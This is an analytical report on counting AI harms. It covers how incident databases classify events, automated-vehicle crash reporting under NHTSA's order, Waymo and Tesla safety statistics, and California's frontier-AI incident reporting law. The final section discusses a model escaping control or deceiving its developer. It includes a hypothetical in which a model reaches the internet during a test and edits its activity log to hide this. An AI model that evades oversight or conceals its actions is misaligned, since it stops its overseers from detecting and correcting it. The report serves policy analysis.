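AIID's editors generally count a near miss only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the example of a robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, which counts as a near miss. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, the event usually doesn't count. Excluding such events is reasonable because the safeguard worked, but it leaves out evidence of how often a safeguard was all that prevented an injury. Airliners' collision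 warnings provide this kind of evidence.

The OECD puts near misses under "hazards", a category that also covers anything that could plausibly lead to harm. Entries in the OECD's AIM for 9 and 10 November 2026 included Norway's limits on new data centres, Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components, and a German official's forecast that AI might eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years. None of these was a near miss in the ordinary sense. AIID's editors would normally leave out a forecast. Hazards made up 37% of AIM's entries around May, so counting every entry as an incident would have overstated the number of incidents by 58%.

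In practice, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's database both record what somebody said had happened. AIID's editors don't decide whether an allegation is true, which is why many of their titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". The AIID site includes a classification of 100 incidents, in which 41 had caused harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, but it does not verify the news articles it relies on.

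The databases differ more over how closely AI must be involved. According to an AIM entry dated 9 November, an outside security firm exploited a flaw in third-party software, exposing data from more than 100 Korean corporate accounts with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. AIM classifies this as an AI incident, but AIID's editors would probably reject it because their rules exclude leaks through ordinary access controls that no AI component caused. AIM also counts the airline Qantas's plan to cut 850 jobs as it outsources work and adopts AI. AIID has an entry on layoffs at Meta, but it concerns an allegation that an AI-assisted process disproportionately selected employees on protected leave.

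Suppose a novelist sues a company for training a model on her books without permission. The OECD's definition includes breaches of intellectual property law, so AIM could count the case. AIID's editors do not accept a case merely because somebody collected data to train AI. The AIAAIC repository covers "controversies" as well as incidents, so the lawsuit would fit there even if it were not considered an incident. Sidhu and colleagues quote AIAAIC's definition of an incident, which requires a "sudden" event, and a lawsuit over years of data collection might not meet it.

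### When one failure recurs

AIID separates incidents from "issues", which are risks that have not yet produced a known harmful event. McGregor, Paeth and Lam proposed this split in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), after reports that did not qualify as incidents had piled up for two years. For example, they had at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints but knew of no case in which it had misidentified a Palestinian. They modelled the split on computer security, where people record software flaws separately from the break-ins that use them, so that they can fix a flaw before anyone exploits it.

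They then considered what would happen if every misidentification at the checkpoints came to light. They introduced the "variant" because recording each one as a separate incident would soon overwhelm the editors. A variant is a further event with the same AI system, similar causes and similar harms. If the checkpoint system misidentified 5,000 people, AIID could record one incident and 4,999 variants. The incident total would rise by one, as it would if the system had misidentified one person.

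This saves work and keeps a single product from dominating the database, but the total can stay almost flat while harm grows. Editors also use judgement, and may create a new incident instead of a variant if combining the events would hide important differences. As a result, recent entries vary widely in scale. One covers Discord's automated moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. Two others cover delivery robots from different companies that each hit a Chicago bus shelter, two days apart.

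*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes even harder cases. In the Netherlands, officials wrongly accused families of childcare benefits fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, and the harm continued long afterwards because some children went into foster care. The database's editors could have counted each family separately, but they recorded the whole scandal as one incident. They also have a single entry for a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that covers more than a dozen fatal accidents, because the reports lacked the detail needed to separate them.

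Some harms may not have an identifiable victim. YouTube's recommendations reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. Perhaps no single viewer was harmed, but the effect on political debate could be serious. AIID includes the case, but Paeth and colleagues admit that such incidents are among the hardest to compare with others. Even for an ordinary accident, editors have to judge whether the harm would have happened without AI, which is sometimes impossible to know.

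The current guide allows editors to record a coordinated campaign as one incident and create a separate entry for a notable event within it. A disinformation operation with one especially damaging video could therefore add two incidents to the total, both supported by the same news article. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to create a separate entry for every post or target.

AIM has the opposite problem, because its software often splits one event into several. It adds articles to an event for four days. After that, it compares new events with similar existing ones, but OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* warns that later articles are still likely to become separate entries. A death, the family's lawsuit and a settlement could appear as three incidents in AIM, while AIID would normally group them as one.

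Mengesha and colleagues measured the effect by searching both databases for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm among American users, or failed to discourage it. Matching entries in AIM rose nearly tenfold, from eight for 2024 to 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, which is too small a change to reveal a trend.

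AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 were individual cases, more than the larger AIM database had, although the two searches were not identical. The researchers also used a language model to estimate how many harmful conversations each entry described. The total was two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two broad entries accounted for almost all of the 2025 estimate, and one of them was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. The same database therefore showed a sixfold rise in entries and at least a five-thousandfold rise in estimated harmful conversations.

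### How fast the totals are growing

AIM draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. About 1,000 events a day have some connection to AI, and AIM uses language models to classify which of them are incidents or hazards. The OECD says in one place that an average of around 10 a day qualify, and in another that 30 do.

The published totals suggest a less regular pace. The OECD listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards when its latest entry was from 16 September 2026. By 29 September the total was 17,991, an increase of about 73 a day. Over the next six weeks, it added almost the same number again, at about 22 a day. The faster growth in September may reflect an unusually high number of new incidents, but the addition of a batch of older events could also explain it. In November 2024 the OECD replaced its earlier machine-learning method with language models, and it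 has been using the new method to reclassify older entries. Until that is finished, counts from before and after the change may not be comparable.

The OECD also reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. This decline is not evidence that AI has become safer, because the share would also fall if newspapers published more stories about AI companies' stock prices and the number of people harmed stayed the same.

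AIID is growing more slowly. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025, and the next two quarters added 108 and 109. In May to July 2026, the number rose 36% to 148. Atherton (2026), in a later *AI Incident Roundup*, cautions against treating the clusters in this batch as a measure of how often harm occurred. After noticing reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election, he searched the local press and then worked backwards to find earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo. Without those 15, the rise would have been about 22%.

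There is no recent total for AIAAIC to compare. beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies* reprints a description of the repository as having more than 1,000 entries, listed by the year they were added. A yearly count based on those dates would partly measure how much time contributors had to add entries.

### Six filters between a harm and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm has to pass through before it appears in a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. One of their examples is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language.

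Before a database can count an incident, somebody first has to notice it. A robotaxi hitting a pedestrian is obvious at once, but slow, widely spread harms are easily missed. An applicant who is refused a loan sees only the bank's decision in their own case. To notice a pattern in the refusals, somebody would have to compare many applicants from different postcodes.

Even an applicant who suspects unfair treatment may attribute it to a bank employee or a general lending policy rather than to AI. The same can happen when AI contributes to a decision that a person formally makes. When a chatbot gives a shocking answer, by contrast, there is little doubt that AI was involved.

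Someone then has to keep a record. The bank may not have stored the model's inputs and outputs, or may have deleted them. Companies also have a legal reason not to write down what went wrong. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), by AIID's founder, explains that people who sue a company may be able to obtain its internal records of harm. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand other lawsuits pending. Many companies collect complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information without describing it as harm.

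Those records help outsiders only if someone discloses them, and the bank has little reason to do so. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would share incident data with AIID, but after eight years they have not done so in the way he wanted. Governments can also withhold information, as in Mengesha and colleagues' example of terrorism cases that authorities suppress for national security.

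If a local newspaper reports the bank's model, the story still has to get into a database. By about May 2026, AIID had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from just 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors seem to send in articles they happen to read, though some use alerts or search in other languages. Atherton's work on Kosovo shows how much a determined search can add, but he can't do the same for every country at once.

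The last filter is scope. Suppose the newspaper reports that the model refused twice as many loans in some postcodes, but the report does not identify any particular decision or group of applicants. AIID's editors would treat this as an issue instead of an incident, because their rules require an identifiable event. The harm could pass the first five filters and still not appear in the incident total.

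The filters compound, so small differences at each one can produce a large difference in the final record. If a dramatic chatbot failure has a 90% chance of passing each filter and a quieter failure like the bank's has a 50% chance, about 53% of the chatbot failures will reach the database, but fewer than 2% of the banking failures will. Even if the two were equally common, the database would contain 34 times as many chatbot failures. These percentages are invented, but they show how badly a comparison between kinds of harm can mislead.

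Mengesha and colleagues argue that the totals are still a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much goes unreported. This is plausible for AI harm as a whole, but duplicates and unproven allegations could make the count for a narrow category too high, as the 77 self-harm entries on AIM show.

### Did AI incidents rise by 55% last year?

The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, is a common source for headlines about rising AI incidents. The 2026 edition reports 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to the security firm RockCyber. The count rose 55%, after rising 56% the year before.

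The figures come from AIID. Booth (2026) also used AIID data in TIME to report a 50% year-over-year rise from 2022 to 2024, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) charts AIID data. The MIT tracker's trends also depend on AIID. Similar rises in all four places therefore count as a single piece of evidence.

Greater use of AI could account for the whole increase. Mengesha and colleagues cite figures showing that ChatGPT grew from 300 million weekly users in January 2025 to about 850 million in December. If incidents rose by 55% while use nearly tripled, the risk per use may have fallen. But ChatGPT is only a rough guide to AI use, since AIID also covers robotaxis, facial recognition and many other systems.

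Much of the rise may also come from people using AI to harm others, rather than from AI failing. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* shows that the proportion of intentional incidents has increased every year since 2021. Of the 148 incidents AIID added from May to July 2026, 27 concerned scams and impersonation and another 25 concerned political influence. A rise in deepfake scams is weak evidence of whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice or a robotaxi stops for pedestrians.

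Changes in attention are harder to measure. More journalists now cover AI, and they may mention its role in a fraud or court case where they would once have left it out. AIID's editors and contributors may also search more thoroughly in some years than in others. The editorial rules change too; AIID describes its criteria as a "growing rule set". The guide published in October 2026 could affect the next comparison, especially if editors more often record both a campaign and an event within it.

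The totals also depend on when they are counted. Our World in Data warns that AIID's figures for past years keep changing. At least 37 of the incidents that AIID added from May to July 2026 had happened in 2025, and at least four had happened in 2024. If the AI Index counted incidents by the date they happened, and made its count before May, these additions would raise its 2025 total from 362 to about 399. Compared with the original 233 for 2024, that would be a rise of 71% instead of 55%.

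The AI Index seems to have avoided this mistake. Its 2025 and 2026 editions both give 233 incidents for 2024, which suggests that it compares each year's first count with the previous year's first count. If so, editors had about as long to find the incidents of 2024 as those of 2025. This makes the comparison fairer, but it cannot correct for a more thorough search or greater press interest in the second year.

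The true rise in harm could also be larger than 55%, because journalists are likely to report the first few cases of a new kind of harm and lose interest once it becomes common. Mengesha and colleagues say that sexual deepfakes made without the victim's consent are now so widespread that surveys would measure them better than incident reports. A case of one pupil making such images in 2023 might have appeared in the national news, but if pupils at hundreds of schools do it now, most of the victims may never appear in AIID.

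## How do reporting cutoffs shape the crash record of automated vehicles?

Reporting to the AI Incident Database is voluntary, but American companies that build or run automated vehicles must report many of their crashes to the government. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, issued a "Standing General Order" on crash reporting to 108 companies, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. The order is the only national reporting requirement of its kind, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) notes in its comment *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). NHTSA has amended the order three times, most recently in June 2025, when it changed which crashes companies must report.

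### Who reports, and when

The order covers two kinds of system. An automated driving system, such as the one in a Waymo robotaxi, does all of the driving in at least some conditions. A "Level 2" driver-assistance system, such as Ford's BlueCruise or Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must pay full attention throughout.

A crash is reportable only if the system was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the moment it ended. If a driver switches the system off ten seconds before hitting a lorry, the crash still meets this test. The test also covers a crash in which the driver tried to switch the system on but it did not engage. NHTSA chose a window this long to cover the handover between car and driver, when people may be confused about which is in control.

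Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a robotaxi can be involved in a crash without touching anything, for example if its braking allegedly caused another car to swerve into a fence. Near misses do not count, because a crash requires an impact that caused, or allegedly caused, some damage or injury. NHTSA has declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies.

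The duty to report also depends on the company knowing about the crash. It begins when the company receives "notice" from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story, even if the company has not confirmed the facts. This works well for robotaxis, which record a lot of data and belong to fleets that their operators watch closely. But Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and some send little data back to the manufacturer.

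Consumer Reports (2026) gave NHTSA two examples involving Ford's BlueCruise. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia when federal investigators contacted it a month later. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed that programme to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports wanted NHTSA to require any manufacturer technically able to monitor its cars to identify crashes. NHTSA kept its definition and replied, correctly, that notice can already come from any source, but this does not help when no source contacts the company.

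A manufacturer with good crash data may report more crashes than one with poor data, even if its cars are safer. NHTSA gives this warning on its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* web page, where it publishes the reports.

### What changed in June 2025

The table compares the current order with the previous version, NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023).

| Rule | May 2023 to June 2025 | Since 16 June 2025 |
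|---|---|---|
| Death, or anyone taken to hospital | Both systems, within one day, with an update on day 10 | Both systems, within five days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user" | Any involvement, within one day, with an update on day 10 | Only if a vehicle strikes them, within five days |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | Both systems, within five days | No change |
| Any vehicle towed away | Both systems, within five days | Automated driving systems only, within five days |
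| Other crashes of automated driving systems | All, monthly | Monthly, if damage should exceed $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit another vehicle or object or was the only vehicle involved |
| Other Level 2 crashes | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Two companies responsible for one vehicle | Both report | One reports, unless the other has materially different information |
| Later updates | Any important new information | Only changes to nine listed items |
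| Months with nothing to report | Company must confirm this | No report |

If another car bumped a robotaxi waiting at a red light and did $800 of damage, the operator would have had to report the crash in May 2025 but not in July 2025. If the robotaxi had rolled into the other car instead, the operator would still have to report it, even for a $200 scratch. NHTSA designed the rule this way to filter out crashes in which someone else hit a stationary automated vehicle, because it says such "fender benders" rarely help its investigators.

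That makes sense for any one crash, but a robotaxi can contribute to crashes in which it is hit, for example by repeatedly stopping where other drivers do not expect it to. Investigators might not learn of the problem until one of those crashes causes $1,000 of damage or injures someone. NHTSA acknowledges that automated vehicles can contribute to crashes while stationary, and says it also relies on consumer complaints and news reports. The company estimates the damage, so the new cutoff also gives the company some of the discretion that police in Washington had over the value of stolen property.

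The change for Level 2 cars may matter more. If a car using driver assistance hits a concrete barrier and needs a tow truck, the manufacturer no longer has to report the crash unless an airbag deployed, someone went to hospital or a vehicle struck a vulnerable road user. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* identifies this as the most notable cut. A crash that leaves a car undriveable can reveal a fault in the driver-assistance system even if no one was hurt.

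The definition of when a crash involves a vulnerable road user also narrowed. Under the old rule, if a Level 2 car braked for a pedestrian who had stepped into the road and was rear-ended, the manufacturer had to report the crash because the pedestrian had allegedly contributed to it. Now the manufacturer has to report such a crash only if another trigger applies.

The longer deadline should have little effect on the totals. NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that the one-day deadline required companies to keep staff available on weekends, while the agency's own follow-up often did not begin for several days.

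NHTSA had changed the order before. Its *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) replaced the original after only six weeks. According to Walters and Watkins's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (2023), the 2023 amendment introduced the five-day deadline for less serious crashes and revised the definition of "engaged". In May 2026, after considering 14 public comments, NHTSA kept the 2025 rules unchanged. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) says the agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which could bring further changes.

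The same notice defends the 30-second window partly because changing it would make new reports hard to compare with old ones. The $1,000 cutoff and the new tow-away rule also make that comparison hard.

### How many crashes dropped out?

NHTSA expects the companies' paperwork to fall by 39%, from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. Much of the saving comes from ending duplicate reports, routine updates and monthly confirmations that nothing had happened, and NHTSA also expects experienced companies to work faster. The 39% therefore does not measure the share of crashes that dropped out.

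NHTSA's forecasts allow a rough estimate of the $1,000 rule's effect. The agency expects about 5,425 reports a year of crashes involving automated driving systems, including 2,810 five-day reports and 2,615 monthly ones. The crashes that the rule removed would have been in the monthly group. If the rule removed a quarter of the monthly reports that the old order would have produced, there would have been about 3,490 without it, and the new total for both groups is 14% lower as a result. If it removed half, the new total is 33% lower. Those shares are guesses, but the effect could be large even though every serious crash is still reportable.

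A researcher could get a better estimate by applying the new triggers to reports from before June 2025, which NHTSA has kept online. Level 2 tow-aways with no airbag deployment, hospital visit or pedestrian should be fairly easy to pick out. Crashes with under $1,000 of damage would be harder, because companies had no reason to check whether damage reached that cutoff before it existed.

The new rules also change the mix of reported crashes. Suppose a fleet had 100 crashes a year, 20 of them serious, and the new rules removed 30 of the minor ones from the record. The serious share would rise from 20% to 29% even if the driving stayed the same. The share of crashes in which the automated vehicle hit something would also rise, because the rules mainly remove crashes in which something hit the vehicle.

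Two other changes affect the totals. Ending duplicate reports lowers the number of reports but not the number of crashes. NHTSA gives each incident an identifier so that readers can match duplicates, but this fails if details such as the vehicle's identification number are missing or wrong. NHTSA also now sorts crashes by the system that was on at the time instead of the system the vehicle had. Some companies confused the two kinds of system in earlier reports, and NHTSA is still working with them to correct this.

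### What a redacted report leaves out

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but companies may ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information. These are the software version, whether the vehicle was within its "operational design domain" (the roads, weather and other conditions it was designed for), and all or part of the written narrative. For the narrative, a company must bracket the words it wants withheld and justify the request. NHTSA keeps those words confidential until its chief counsel rules on the request. NHTSA also removes personal information, the exact date and the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number.

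If a report about a robotaxi that hit a cyclist had all three items redacted, a reader could still learn the company, the car model, the month, the road type, what the car was doing just before the crash, whether an airbag deployed and how serious the injury was. These details are enough to count and categorize the crash.

In the full report, the company might add that the cyclist came out from behind a parked van, that the car braked late, and that the rain was heavier than the car's designers had allowed for. Or it might write that the cyclist rode into the side of a stopped car. The two crashes would look similar in a table, but only the first suggests something for engineers to fix. If the company also hides the software version, outsiders cannot tell whether five similar crashes followed the same update.

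A crash narrative can also show who was in control. In July 2026, Tesla filed four more crash reports for its automated driving system, including one classified as a remote operator collision, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. Such a crash could point to a problem with the software, the remote operator or the connection between them, but a crash count would not show which.

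Consumer Reports accepts that some technical specifications are trade secrets, but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. NHTSA replied that the law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, and that it had limited what companies can claim as confidential. NHTSA's investigators see the unredacted reports, so redaction mainly restricts what researchers, journalists and state governments can learn.

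### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Reports to NHTSA do not include how many miles each company drove, so crash rates depend on mileage from other sources. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). By the end of June 2026, Waymo's published figures for five metropolitan areas totaled 271 million. Roughly a third of its driverless miles therefore came in those six months, so its crash reports should have risen quickly even if its cars were as safe as before.

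Waymo calculates a crash rate from its mileage and the crashes it has reported to NHTSA, then compares it with the rate for human drivers in the same areas. The first difficulty is finding human crashes that meet the same definition, because Waymo's cars record contacts that a human driver would never report. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), a company paper, included contacts between vehicles at less than 2 miles per hour and a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. It warned against comparing these events with police figures and cited an NHTSA estimate that 60% of crashes that cause only property damage are never reported to the police.

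If that estimate is right, police figures contain only 40 of every 100 such crashes, and multiplying them by 2.5 gives the true number. Suppose that police record four minor crashes per million miles of human driving, and a robotaxi company reports six. The robotaxis' crash rate looks 50% higher than the human rate, but correcting the human figure to ten makes it 40% lower. Because the result depends on the estimate of unreported crashes, minor crashes are a poor basis for comparison.

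Researchers can avoid much of the problem by counting only robotaxi crashes that the police also recorded, or by choosing outcomes that are hard to overlook, such as an airbag deployment. They also have to compare crashed vehicles per mile for both humans and robotaxis. When two human drivers collide, police record one crash involving two human-driven vehicles, while a crash between a Waymo and another car involves only one Waymo. Dividing human crashes by all the miles that humans drive would therefore make people look safer than they are.

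Kusano and colleagues (2024) compared crashed-vehicle rates for Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles with human rates, correcting for vehicle type, road type and under-reporting. According to the summary of their results in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Waymo's rate was 55% lower than the human rate for police-reported crashes and 80% lower for crashes with any reported injury. Both figures cover the same miles and cars, so the gap between them comes from the definition of a crash.

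Waymo's latest figures run to the end of June 2026. They include all crashes that meet each definition, whoever was at fault. Waymo gives the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, and the other columns are approximate values calculated from those two figures.

| Crash definition | Reduction | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
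|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 185 | 1,026 | 0.68 | 3.8 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 78 | 435 | 0.29 | 1.6 |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The 95% reduction is the most striking figure but also the least certain, because it is based on only about three serious crashes. Chance alone could have made that count much higher or lower. By a standard calculation, the true reduction is between about 85% and 99%, which is still a large improvement, though this range doesn't account for any error in the human benchmark.

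The airbag figure is probably the most useful of the three. It is based on far more crashes than the serious-injury figure, and identifying an airbag deployment requires less judgement than deciding whether someone with a sore neck was injured. It also agrees with the any-injury figure, so a generous correction for unreported injuries is less likely to explain Waymo's advantage.

In June 2025 Waymo changed its safety website to focus on the most severe outcomes, according to its *Safety Impact Data Hub Release Notes* (2025). Crashes with these outcomes matter most, and people are most likely to report them. The change also draws attention away from police-reported crashes, for which the early study had found a smaller advantage, but it is not evidence that Waymo was hiding a poor result.

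The amendment to NHTSA's order took effect four days later. It should not affect the airbag series, because every airbag deployment is still reportable. It is slightly more likely to affect the any-injury series. If a car bumps a stationary Waymo, causing less than $1,000 in damage, and a passenger complains of neck pain but doesn't go to hospital, Waymo may no longer have to report the crash. Waymo could still include such crashes from its own records, but outsiders could not check them against NHTSA's data.

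Waymo has an interest in these comparisons, so independent ones are valuable. In July 2026, IIHS published a study of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The study counted "police-reportable" crashes and found that Waymo did worse than humans in one of the four cities, Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The overall rate implies only about 64 Waymo crashes in all four cities, so the rate for any one city could easily be misleading.

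Insurance claims provide another check, since they don't depend on what the police record. One comparison found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims for Waymo than for drivers in general. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. But these were claims by other people against the vehicle's insurer, and such claims mostly arise when the vehicle may have been at fault. They would leave out many crashes in which somebody else drove into a Waymo.

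All of these comparisons favour Waymo overall, but the reduction ranges from 55% to 95% depending on the definition, the period and the cities. Anyone who quotes a single percentage should say which kind of crash it refers to.

### Tesla's different definition

Tesla has for years published its own comparison in a quarterly Vehicle Safety Report. For 2025 it reported roughly one crash for every 6 to 7.5 million miles driven with Autopilot, compared with about one for every 700,000 miles of American driving overall. Taken at face value, these figures would make driving with Autopilot about nine or ten times as safe.

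Tesla counts a crash in its Autopilot figure if an airbag or other active restraint deployed in the Tesla and Autopilot was on at impact or within the five seconds before it. NHTSA's window is 30 seconds. A crash in which the driver took over from Autopilot ten seconds before impact can therefore count in NHTSA's data but not in Tesla's figure.

Tesla's airbag rule also differs from Waymo's, which counts airbag deployments in any vehicle. If a Tesla clips another car and only the other car's airbags deploy, Tesla's measure can miss the crash. It can also miss a collision that sends a pedestrian to hospital, because hitting a person often does not set off a car's airbags. Tesla defends its cutoff by saying it captures nearly every crash at about 12 miles per hour or more, whoever was at fault.

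Critics have objected more to the comparison than to the cutoff. People use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and Teslas are newer than the average American car. If drivers had 0.5 crashes per million miles on highways and 2 on other roads, and a third of all driving were on highways, the overall rate would be 1.5. If 90% of Autopilot miles were on highways, the rate with Autopilot would be 0.65 even if Autopilot made no difference, and Autopilot would appear to have more than halved the risk.

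In late 2025 Tesla began to publish separate highway and non-highway figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its more advanced driver-assistance system. That addresses part of the objection, but a human driver can still prevent a crash when the software makes a mistake. Tesla's figures therefore measure the driver and the software together, unlike Waymo's, which come from cars with nobody at the wheel.

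## Which events must developers of frontier AI models report by law?

American companies must report many automated-vehicle crashes to the federal government, but no federal law clearly requires them to report when an AI model escapes its controls, as Fischer and Presta noted in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). The binding rules are those of California, the European Union and, from 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois. They apply mainly to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which the laws define mostly by the computing power used to train them.

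### Who must report in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since the start of 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

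Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the law sets a penalty for failing to report only for large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. Few smaller companies can afford the computing power needed to train a frontier model, though a well-funded start-up with few customers might.

Developers must report incidents whether or not they have released the model. The state's reporting form must include a field for whether the incident was associated with internal use, and the law covers a developer as soon as it starts training the model. But the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so read literally, it may not cover misbehavior that occurs before training passes that threshold.

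### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Two of the four kinds of event are reportable only if they cause death or bodily injury. In one, someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), or accesses or changes them without permission. The other is a loss of control over the model.

The law also counts harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or carried out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person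 did it.

A developer would not have to report an escaped model solely because it destroyed $900 million of other companies' data, if nobody was injured. A $2 billion cyberattack in which criminals used a model but directed it at every step also would not by itself require a report, unless somebody was hurt in one of the ways the law lists.

Deception by a model is the only event that developers may have to report before anyone has been harmed. They must report it if the model uses "deceptive techniques" against the developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, and if the deception happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

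The exception for evaluations applies only to deception, so the reporting requirement would still cover a model that injured someone during a test. The evaluation must also be designed to elicit this behaviour, which most naturally means that it tests whether a model will deceive its developer. For example, a developer might test whether a model can break into a practice network, and the model might reach the real internet and edit its activity log to hide this. The exception probably would not apply, because the test was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception.

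The episode might still not be reportable, because the developer would have to decide whether it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the law gives no test for that. There would be no reportable deception if the model had reached the internet without hiding anything from its developer, or if it had deceived only the owner of a website it broke into.

### Fifteen days, or 24 hours

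Besides reporting to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

The 24-hour deadline is of limited use because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. Suppose thieves steal a model's weights in March and use the model in June in an attack that injures someone. Neither deadline applies in March because the theft has not yet hurt anybody, even if the developer has good reason to think an attack is coming. The 15-day deadline starts running in June, when the developer discovers the injury and its connection to the theft. Except in cases of deception, the 24-hour rule therefore requires developers to warn the authorities only of further harm, after the first harm has happened.

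### How the definition changed during drafting

An earlier draft of the bill would have made the theft reportable in March. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July, describes that draft. The table compares the draft with the law that the governor signed on 29 September.

| Event | Draft of July 2025 | Law as enacted |
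|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or theft | Reportable in itself | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | If it causes death, bodily injury or damage to "rights in money or property" | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | If outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk |
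| Catastrophic harm to people | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
| Catastrophic damage | More than $1 billion from a single incident, "scheme, or course of conduct" | More than $1 billion from a single incident |
| Catastrophic cyberattack | The model conducts it or assists in it | The model acts with no meaningful human oversight |

By its September hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was describing the bill as narrowed "to address opposition concerns". Its list of changes included limiting certain categories to events that "actually result in harm". Anthropic supported the bill, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups opposed it unless it was amended.

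Halving the number of victims broadened the law by lowering the cutoff for catastrophic harm, but an event that kills or seriously injures between 51 and 100 people is unlikely to go unnoticed without a report. The narrower rules on weights, loss of control and deception probably matter more, because outsiders might never learn about these events. The change from a "course of conduct" to a single incident also affects how incidents are counted. If a model stole $100 million on each of 20 occasions, the losses could have been added together under the earlier wording, but the final wording gives the developer reason to treat them as 20 incidents, all far below the cutoff.

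The revenue threshold also rose, from the $100 million that the committee proposed in July to $500 million. This reduced the number of companies that the state could penalise for failing to report incidents, although by then the bill required every frontier developer, including smaller ones, to report them. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.

The July draft would also have required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Under the final law, large developers instead send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The state may learn of a danger inside a company before any incident occurs, without the public knowing.

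Some of the wider wording survived in the law's chapter on whistleblower protection, which has its own definition of a critical safety incident. That definition includes a theft of weights that causes only property damage, and it is not limited to frontier models. But it only helps determine which employees have protection and does not widen the duty to report.

### What California will publish

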